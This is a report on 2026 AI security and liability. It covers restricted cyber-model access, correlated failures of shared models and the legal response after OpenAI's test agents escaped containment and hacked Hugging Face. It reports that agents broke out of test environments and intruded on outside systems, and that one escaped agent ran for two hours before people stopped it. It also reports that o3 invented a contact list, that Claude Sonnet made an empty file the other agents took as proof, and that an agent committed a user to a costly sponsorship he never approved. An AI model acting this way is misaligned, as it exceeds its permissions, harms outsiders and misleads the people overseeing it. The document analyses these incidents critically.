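To get the models back, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began drafting a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. Scores would depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

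Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. The June episode supports that view, whichever side was right about the risk, because there was no public standard for either Anthropic's release of the model or the department's decision to stop it.

### Who chooses the defenders

Anthropic chose the later Glasswing members by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every dental clinic that runs Windows. The approach helps less with software that only a few hundred clinics use, because its maker would not meet the threshold.

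The company also had a commercial interest in whom it admitted. Once the free credits ran out, members were to pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. There is no evidence that this influenced who got in, but nobody independent chose the members. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an outside body might eventually be better suited to such work.

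Since October, security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws have been able to apply for the tier meant for defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the tier that adds simulated attacks. The least restricted tier is for those authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member. This adds a public check on the company's choices, but it also gives the government a say in which foreign power companies can test their defences with the best tools. The June order had already shown how quickly foreign users can lose access.

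### Wide access and other developers

The strongest reason to widen access is the number of people who need it. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. In June, it also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If criminals will soon have such models, withholding the models from a small software firm only leaves the firm unprepared.

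The reply is that even a few months matter if defenders use them to install patches. An early general release would have given criminals the same exploits while thousands of flaws were still unpatched. In August Anthropic adopted a compromise that lets business customers see the results of a Mythos 5 scan of their code without using the model directly. This gives more defenders the findings but doesn't help those who lack the time to act on them.

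One developer's restraint can't hold back the others, and it may cost that developer sales, as in an adoption race. In October, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites whose programming language can be identified. The blog post *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) reports that several of the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan was to keep the details secret until a patch was ready, but the secrecy ended more than six hours early, and Amazon had seen attacks four days before the planned date. OpenAI led the team that wrote the fixes. The episode shows that dangerous discoveries no longer depended on access to Anthropic's model. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had matched Mythos at developing exploits, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

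Attacks have become cheaper too. After an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, researchers at the security company Claroty developed working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes, using about $6 worth of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* describes this test and a criminal who used agents to break into more than 100 companies. On the defenders' side, it mentions a record Microsoft update that fixed over 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude's help.

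Experts interviewed for The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* agreed that defenders now have less time, but they did not all agree that attackers will win. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, argued that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that Garrity credits to Anthropic. The count doesn't show whether the rest are hard to exploit or were patched in time.

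Hurried patching also carries risks. When outages hit American airlines, banks and email in November, many people suspected a common cause. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only one outage, in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, had an official link to AI. The agency was patching a flaw that researchers had discovered with heavy AI assistance. Companies and governments will need experienced staff to make such repairs safely, but the main US cybersecurity agency has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration.

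## Shared models and correlated failures

A flaw in a widely used AI model, like a flaw in widely used software, exposes everyone who uses it. The resulting correlated failures can do much more damage than the same number of scattered ones, because the people and backup systems that deal with failures are usually prepared for only a few at a time.

### Why agents fail together

The simplest cause of correlated failures is that agents run on the same model. If the model misreads a certain kind of payslip, every lender that uses it will misjudge the same applicants. Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a region that grows a single crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal analysis, in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result as showing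 that society can be worse off when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each firm has. An applicant whom one lender underrates may still get a loan, but only from a lender that uses a different algorithm.

Different models can also share faults if their developers trained them on similar data. Shavit and colleagues point out that a prompt designed to corrupt one model often works on similarly trained models. Agents share infrastructure too, so a power cut or a cloud failure can stop them all, however good their models are. Agents can also pass errors to one another through messages and shared files.

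Agents can cause trouble together even when none of them has made a mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a market where shopping agents choose among a few insurers or energy companies. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. It raises the price to cope with the demand, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats.

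### The loan chatbots

Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan chatbot fails 1% of the time and which has a few employees to handle the failures. Suppose the company receives 1,000 applications a day and has enough staff to process 20 by hand. The table compares a chatbot whose failures are independent with one that fails on every application one day in a hundred and works perfectly on the other days.

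| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average needing a person | 10 a day | 10 a day |
| Most days | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Bad day | More than 20, less than once in 600 days | 1,000, once in 100 days |
| Time to clear a bad day's cases | Slightly over a day | 50 days |

The staff's average workload is the same in both cases. But after a shared failure, applicants wait about 25 days on average, and by then some will have lost the house they wanted to buy.

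Even weakly correlated failures can cause problems. If each of n applications fails on a given day with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two failures, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, it is about 3 if ρ is zero and about 10 if ρ is 0.01. A correlation too weak to notice between two applications therefore roughly triples the daily variation, and a team that can handle 20 failures a day may often be too small.

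Routine data can hide this risk. A report that gives only the average failure rate shows 1% in both columns of the table. Daily figures are more informative, but a 90-day trial has a 40% chance of including no common failure (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The chatbot would then look flawless, and the company might cut staff it will later need. Processing more applications a day doesn't help, because 90,000 applications over 90 days are only 90 tests of whether the whole system goes down. The company would need about 300 days without a common failure to be 95% confident that such failures happen on fewer than one day in a hundred.

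Real chatbots probably fail in both ways. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of applications independently and also breaks down completely once every 1,000 days on average. It has a 69% chance of going a year without a breakdown, and its records for that year would look the same as those of a chatbot that never breaks down. As Shavit and colleagues note, an employee who wants to keep extra staff would struggle to justify the cost.

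Falling back on human workers can also fail when several companies need them at once. If ten lenders use the same chatbot and it fails, leaving 10,000 applications that need a person on the same day, all ten lenders may call the same temp agencies. Over time, fewer people may still know how to assess a loan.

### Outages at Anthropic

On 24 August 2026, Anthropic reported elevated errors on its models Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. According to Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API*, the problems affected the chatbot, the coding agent and the API that connects other companies' software to the models. Developers reported failed requests in live products. On Downdetector, which collects outage reports, 41% of complaints concerned the coding agent and 31% the chatbot. One user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* warned that people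 who had left agents working overnight would find in the morning that the work had not been done.

Neither article gives a cause or an estimate of the losses, and complaints don't show how many customers had a working fallback. But the models listed include both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so a company that ran its agent on the first and kept the second in reserve would have had trouble with both. The common weak point can also be outside the models. *Claude AI outage resolved* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a failure on 13 November in the system that logs users in.

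An earlier outage, on 24 February, hinted at how much people had come to rely on these tools. The figure in NDTV's headline, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, comes from a joke by Yuchen Jin, a startup founder who also admitted to not having typed a line of code in two months. Another developer worried about forgetting how to code. These are only anecdotes, but they fit Shavit and colleagues' concern that human skills will fade until people can no longer take over when an agent fails.

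### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A backup model from another company would have helped in August, but it helps less when both models give the same wrong answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

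| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the AI company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

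The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. Two strangers might fall for the same trick option, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions. The measure also doesn't count how often the models fail on the same questions, which matters more when one model is a backup for another. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

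That assumption matters for methods that rely on several agents checking one another. It underlies the 98.5% success rate calculated earlier for three agents voting on each step of a 50-step task. If half of each agent's errors are shared by all three, the rate falls to about 78%. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. An automatic monitor could miss an agent's mistakes for the same reason.

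People seem to vary more than models do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models' choices were much more alike than people's when neither group was rewarded for agreeing or disagreeing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment in which models stayed similar even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people adjusted.

### When agreement does harm

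In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how similarly AI models trade a financial asset. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining trading was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but seven models form only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect.

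Correlation between models limits how much diversification can reduce the danger. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across N models is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In the experiment, one model's variance was 0.021 and the average could not fall below 0.010, so adding models could remove only about half of the risk.

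Agreement was useful when the agents had good information. In simulated markets, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The test was severe because every comment the agents saw told them to trade on the lower figure, and all the AI traders in each market were copies of one model. A real market would have more varied traders and news.

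Real markets also respond to herding in ways that can reduce it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which the agents at first made almost the same choices. Whether the herding lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. If a popular carrier fills up or becomes expensive, some agents have to go elsewhere.

### Errors that spread between agents

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each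 agent wasted more than eight hours.

The agents came from different companies, but using a mix of models didn't prevent the error from spreading. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have prevented it.

More controlled studies also show that errors can spread between agents. Reid and colleagues cite one on a chain of agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A bad plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In another study, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These experiments don't measure how often errors spread in business. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian companies and startups and found that few organisations deliberately connect several agents so far.

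### Which practices weaken

The Australian report identifies four governance practices that become harder when agents interact.

| Practice | Why it weakens | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tracing an outcome to an agent and a responsible party | Records are scattered, and harm can result from several reasonable actions | Log every step and name an owner for each agent |
| Authorisation: making sure agents act only with permission | An agent can ask another with wider permissions to act for it | Narrow permissions at each handover and check them again before sensitive actions |
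| Oversight: letting people follow the work and step in | Agents do more than reviewers can read | Cap each reviewer's workload and plant errors to see if reviewers notice |
| Evaluation: testing fitness for purpose | Agents that pass tests separately can fail together | Test the whole system and deliberately break parts of it |

A company that runs all the agents can apply these controls itself. When agents from several companies interact on a shared platform, the platform has to set common rules, and combining the companies' records is a separate problem. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to impose rules on everyone.

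To stop errors from spreading, Reid and colleagues suggest that agents exchange structured forms instead of free text, so that agents ask about missing fields instead of guessing. This works less well between companies, which also have to agree on what each field means. In Reid and colleagues' example, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

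Reid and colleagues present these controls as options and leave each organisation to weigh the costs. Few of the controls have a track record with large groups of agents, so it is too early to say which are worth the money.

### Who can see the concentration

A deployer has the most control over its own fallback. To clear 1,000 loan applications in five days, the lender would have to process 200 a day, ten times its current capacity. Keeping enough spare staff for that would be impractical, but the lender could train employees from other departments to help, process urgent applications first, or pay for a second chatbot.

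A second chatbot helps less if it shares points of failure with the first. If each is down one day in 100 and their outages are independent, both are down one day in 10,000. If half of each chatbot's outages instead come from a cloud service that both use, both are down about one day in 200. The lender may not know about the shared service unless the providers disclose it.

The lender also can't see what its competitors use, and a model provider knows only its own customers. Even if every lender keeps a sensible fallback, nobody may notice that most of the country's loans depend on one model. A financial regulator could find out by requiring lenders to report the models and cloud services they rely on. A short form would be little burden for a small lender, but the combined results would need protection because they would be valuable to an attacker.

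Shavit and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole ecosystem of agents to catch widespread problems as they emerge. Reid and colleagues describe how this could work on a shared platform. Companies could be required to report incidents to one another, and the platform could combine their data to detect agents acting in unison. It could then automatically slow transactions or pause trading, as stock exchanges do during a crash. No organisation is currently responsible for doing this across platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that halted everyone's agents would be legally protected.

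An automatic pause also affects the lender the way an outage does, because 1,000 applications suddenly need a person to handle them. Pausing makes sense when agents are doing something harmful, such as approving fraudulent loans, but lenders need a fallback for pauses as well as outages.

### Whether common models are easier to repair

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, arguing that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove because the results depend directly on one ranking. With many algorithms, investigators have to work out how the algorithms interact. The argument also applies to other faults, since one correction to a shared model can protect every customer, including small firms that would never have found the fault themselves.

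Quick repair greatly reduces the backlog from an outage. If applications arrive evenly through the day and the provider restores the chatbot in an hour, only about 42 applications need a person, and the lender's staff can clear them in just over two days. A large provider with engineers on call may well restore service faster than a small one.

Hedden and Raghavan also question the claim that monoculture shuts more people out. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the outcome that matters is who gets a job, and if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out either way. This reply is good for hiring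 but weaker for loans. A lender that wrongly rejects someone doesn't have to lend the money to another applicant, so a shared error can reduce the total number of loans.

Being able to repair a shared model quickly also helps less when nobody notices the fault. People notice an outage within minutes, but a model could slightly underrate self-employed loan applicants for years before anyone noticed. Comparing it with other lenders' models can reveal this, but only if some of them judge differently. A faulty update to a shared model can also reach every customer at once, so providers should release updates to a few customers first.

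Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one that every firm uses. This could be at least as accurate as separate algorithms, though they doubt whether it is practical. Every firm would still depend on one system staying online. For a lender, a shared model with a tested fallback seems reasonable where failures are obvious and easy to reverse. Where errors can stay hidden, it is worth paying for regular checks by people or by a model known to make different mistakes.

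## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face: harm to an outsider and the American legal response

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Unlike a lender that chooses to rely on a shared chatbot and can plan for its failures, Hugging Face had no choice about its exposure to these models.

In the PocketOS case, several companies could each have prevented the damage. Here OpenAI trained the models, built the agents, deployed them and set their goal, so it was the model developer, system provider, deployer and user. OpenAI was therefore the company responsible for the agents, but it is still unclear what American law requires it to do for an outsider.

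Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, without knowing whose they were. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue as saying that the company had already suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

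Hugging Face's staff also had to work out what the agents had reached. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. As mentioned earlier, Hugging Face had trouble getting help from commercial AI models while responding to the hack by OpenAI's agents, probably because of safeguards meant to stop hackers.

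Other outsiders may have had less help finding out who attacked them. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for a time. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The company has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity.

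### A negligence claim, step by step

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). A court may therefore never hear the most obvious claim, Hugging Face's own, but other victims could bring a similar one. They would generally have to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a causal link and a loss that the law recognises, according to Keith's *Panel* (2026).

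People who do something risky generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure anyone it could foreseeably affect, even if they have no contract with them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and if such models get out, the owners of other computers are most obviously at risk.

Whether OpenAI breached that duty is more contentious. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given its poor security practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were necessarily successful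 attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. But if many of these incidents happened before July, OpenAI could hardly have considered another escape a remote possibility, and under the Hand rule a higher probability of harm justifies more expensive precautions.

OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

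OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests, restricted internet access and increased monitoring. These changes suggest that better precautions were available, but California's rules of evidence prevent a claimant from using later improvements to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make safety improvements.

A later episode could matter more for anyone harmed after July. By California's account, another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and OpenAI detected it within minutes. The run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is right, the monitoring worked, but OpenAI had no quick way to interrupt the agent.

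To establish causation, Hugging Face would have to show that reasonable precautions would probably have prevented the break-in, and that the harm was of a foreseeable type. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer usually can't predict the specific route an agent will take to a harmful result. One answer is for courts to ask a more general question, such as whether it was foreseeable that an agent would break its limits. That works well here, because an unauthorised intrusion is an unsurprising failure in a test of hacking ability, but less well for a scheduling assistant that turns to hacking.

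Loss could be the hardest element to prove. If five specialists, each costing $100 an hour, spend ten eight-hour days responding to an intrusion, the work costs $40,000. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage, and it isn't settled when a computer intrusion counts as property damage. Hugging Face might prove that OpenAI was careless and still recover very little. A small company might not sue, since a lawsuit could easily cost more than $40,000.

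### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), lets victims sue for financial losses of at least $5,000. The cost of the five specialists would pass that threshold on their second day. But the Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI meant to run a test, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

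Part of the Act already punishes reckless damage, but only when the person gained access intentionally. Dickinson Wright notes that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which makes it harder for a company to disown what its agent did. But that doesn't show that the company intended the agent to gain access. The company may therefore have to pay for the damage without having committed a crime under this part of the Act.

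Intent is easier to prove when a company deliberately sends its agent into someone else's system, as Amazon accuses the AI search company Perplexity of doing. Intent might also be provable if a developer discovered its agents inside another company's computers and let them continue.

The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that nobody would be held responsible under existing law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is a bigger problem for criminal law than for civil law, because negligence and consumer protection claims don't require intent. Paul Ohm, another law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could both apply (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He also suggested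 amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

### AB 316 and the excuse of autonomy

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI therefore can't defeat a claim under California law by arguing that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative.

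The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. A defendant can argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The second argument may be hard to separate from the one AB 316 bars, because a developer who says its model did something wholly unpredictable is also close to saying that the AI acted by itself. Courts will have to decide how much of that argument to allow.

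Yao observes that the law also leaves open how to divide responsibility among the developer, the user and the design of the system. Suppose a travel agency's booking agent damages a hotel's computer system and costs the hotel $100,000. The model developer, the company that built the agent and the travel agency can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but AB 316 doesn't set how much each should pay. A jury might assign 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the builder and 20% to the agency. For financial losses, California generally lets a victim collect the full amount from any party at fault, who can then pursue the others for their shares. If the other two were bankrupt, the agency would pay the full $100,000 even though it was only 20% at fault.

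Contracts can shift the cost again. Dickinson Wright reports that a leading AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The hotel never signed that contract, so it can still sue the provider. But the clause may help the provider recover the money from the travel agency, which probably couldn't negotiate the terms.

### Suits by people who weren't hacked

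Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. According to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. Even if true, this would not by itself show that OpenAI knew the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

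LASST also has the difficulty that, as far as it knows, no agent has hacked it. It argues that the state's unfair competition law allows it to sue anyway, and it wants a court order against further unauthorised access. It also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but the wording Bot Mutiny quotes refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the provision doesn't apply to a plaintiff who wasn't harmed. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

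Bonta can sue on the public's behalf without having been a victim. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California is also seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties could reach $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled about safety. Either way, the government would receive the penalties, and Hugging Face would still bear the cost of its own response. A court order to change how OpenAI tests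 its models would probably help future victims more than the fines would.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Trump administration wants the threat of lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. This approach works only if victims have a claim they can win, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) often doesn't give them one.

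Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to fill that gap. Congress had not passed it by early November, and the senators will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the bill sets separate tests for the two groups.

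| | Operators, who run an agent | Developers, who build it |
|---|---|---|
| What they knew | They knowingly ran the agent | They knew, or had reason to know, that it could hack |
| What went wrong | The agent recklessly caused hacking damage or loss | They failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| Consequence | Liability under the CFAA | Civil and criminal liability |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". The CFAA already allows up to five years in prison for some first offences involving reckless damage, and Hawley wants heavier criminal penalties. Imprisoning an executive would probably still require proof of what that person knew, which is hard to establish when separate teams build, test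 and monitor a model.

OpenAI would be both operator and developer in a case like Hugging Face's. It could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, since it was testing whether they could. The dispute would shift from whether OpenAI meant to break in to whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the test for breach of duty in negligence law. The bill couldn't make OpenAI criminally liable for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

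The test for operators is less clear. In law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is an odd standard to apply to an agent. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes the idea differently, as liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly. That version makes more sense because it judges a person's decision. Under it, a dental clinic that bought a scheduling assistant from a reputable provider would face little risk of liability, but a firm that gave an agent all of the firm's passwords and ignored warnings could be liable.

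Hawley's bill would still require some fault. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

### Objections and replies

Speakers on the panel that Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind whenever its agent breaks the law. Supporters of the bill can reply that some criminal laws require only recklessness, and that prosecutors would also have to show that reasonable safeguards were missing. This reply is convincing when a company knew its agent could hack and did nothing. It is weaker when the company only "had reason to know", because that is close to ordinary carelessness, for which American law rarely sends people to prison.

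If the law required actual knowledge, a developer that never tested its models for hacking ability could truthfully say it didn't know they could hack, while a more careful competitor that ran the tests would expose itself to prosecution. It seems best to require recklessness for criminal liability but to let victims claim compensation from developers who had reason to know, so that developers still have a financial reason to run the tests.

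Several Republican senators at the September hearing worried more about competition with China. Yao also mentions the concern that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or drive companies to friendlier jurisdictions. Hawley predicted that liability would just make AI companies more careful about how they train their agents. In the two-firm game described earlier, a penalty stops the race only if it applies to both firms. An American law would cover every developer that operates in the United States, so none of them would lose ground to another by being careful. But it would have little effect on a Chinese developer with no American business.

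The burden could also fall unevenly among American companies. A start-up that sells a hacking agent to test customers' security would need to know which safeguards count as reasonable, and it may be less able than OpenAI to pay lawyers to work that out. A published list of accepted safeguards would make liability more predictable for everyone and would help the start-up more than OpenAI.

Open models are harder to fit into the bill. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to hack, somebody removes that safeguard and republishes the model, and a third person uses the new version to attack a hospital. The company knew, or could have known, that others might remove the safeguard, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the law made the company liable for the attack, few companies would publish capable models, and users of sites like Hugging Face would lose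 access to them.

A fairer rule would treat whoever removes the safeguard as the developer of the changed version. AB 316 offers some support for this rule because it also covers people who modify AI. But whoever made the change may be anonymous or have no money, so the hospital might be unable to find them or collect damages. The original developer could still share the blame if it published a dangerous model knowing that anyone could remove the safeguard in minutes.

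### Yao's "reasonable agent" standard

Both negligence law and the Hawley-Murphy bill depend on what counts as a reasonable precaution. Yao's answer starts from the law on people who work for others. Someone who hires an independent contractor chooses the goal but not the method, and usually isn't liable if the method causes harm. Yao applies this to a case from March 2026, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

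Heyneman had approved the goal but not the sponsorship. Yao would therefore place responsibility on the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step, unless Heyneman had knowingly let it spend freely. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee who leaves work to pursue private business. The employer isn't liable for what that employee does, so the user isn't liable for what the agent does, and the developer is instead liable for a defective design.

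Yao's "reasonable agent" standard would require developers to build in four things:

- approval before any action that is irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect third parties
- information about sources and uncertainty when people rely on the agent's advice
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

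These overlap with OpenAI's seven practices, but Yao attaches a legal consequence to poor records. If the company that controls the records fails to keep them properly, a court could assume the missing parts would have counted against the company. This helps an outsider, who otherwise depends on the defendant for most of the evidence.

The standard is also meant to be easy to apply. Judges and juries would check the product's code and records to see whether a feature was present, and wouldn't need to assess a language model's reasoning. However, a feature that is present may not work. An agent might get around an approval step, as OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. The standard would also need to require developers to test these features against agents that try to evade them.

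Yao's distinction between users and developers doesn't help much with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was both. It would matter more if a customer had set the goal. Yao also acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving everything, and that nobody has yet compared the framework with court decisions.

### Harvard's comparison with dogs

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center base their approach on medieval English law on animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by the danger each system poses and whether a person or organisation can answer for it.

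| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

The three researchers compare AI agents to animals. They class New York City's MyCity chatbot as a "Pomeranian". It wrongly told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips, but the city was there to correct it. Under their scheme, owners of "pit bull" agents face closer regulation. "Fox" agents are largely tolerated, though a creator who knowingly shared a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable. The researchers want governments to keep "wolf" agents away from anything dangerous.

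The Hugging Face attack seems closer to an escaped pit bull than to the wolf scenario Harvard Magazine likens it to, because the agents belonged to OpenAI throughout and the company identified them within days. Under traditional common law, owners who knew their dog was dangerous had to pay for its bites however carefully they had kept it. By that analogy, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation even if its safeguards had been reasonable, which goes further than the Hawley-Murphy bill.

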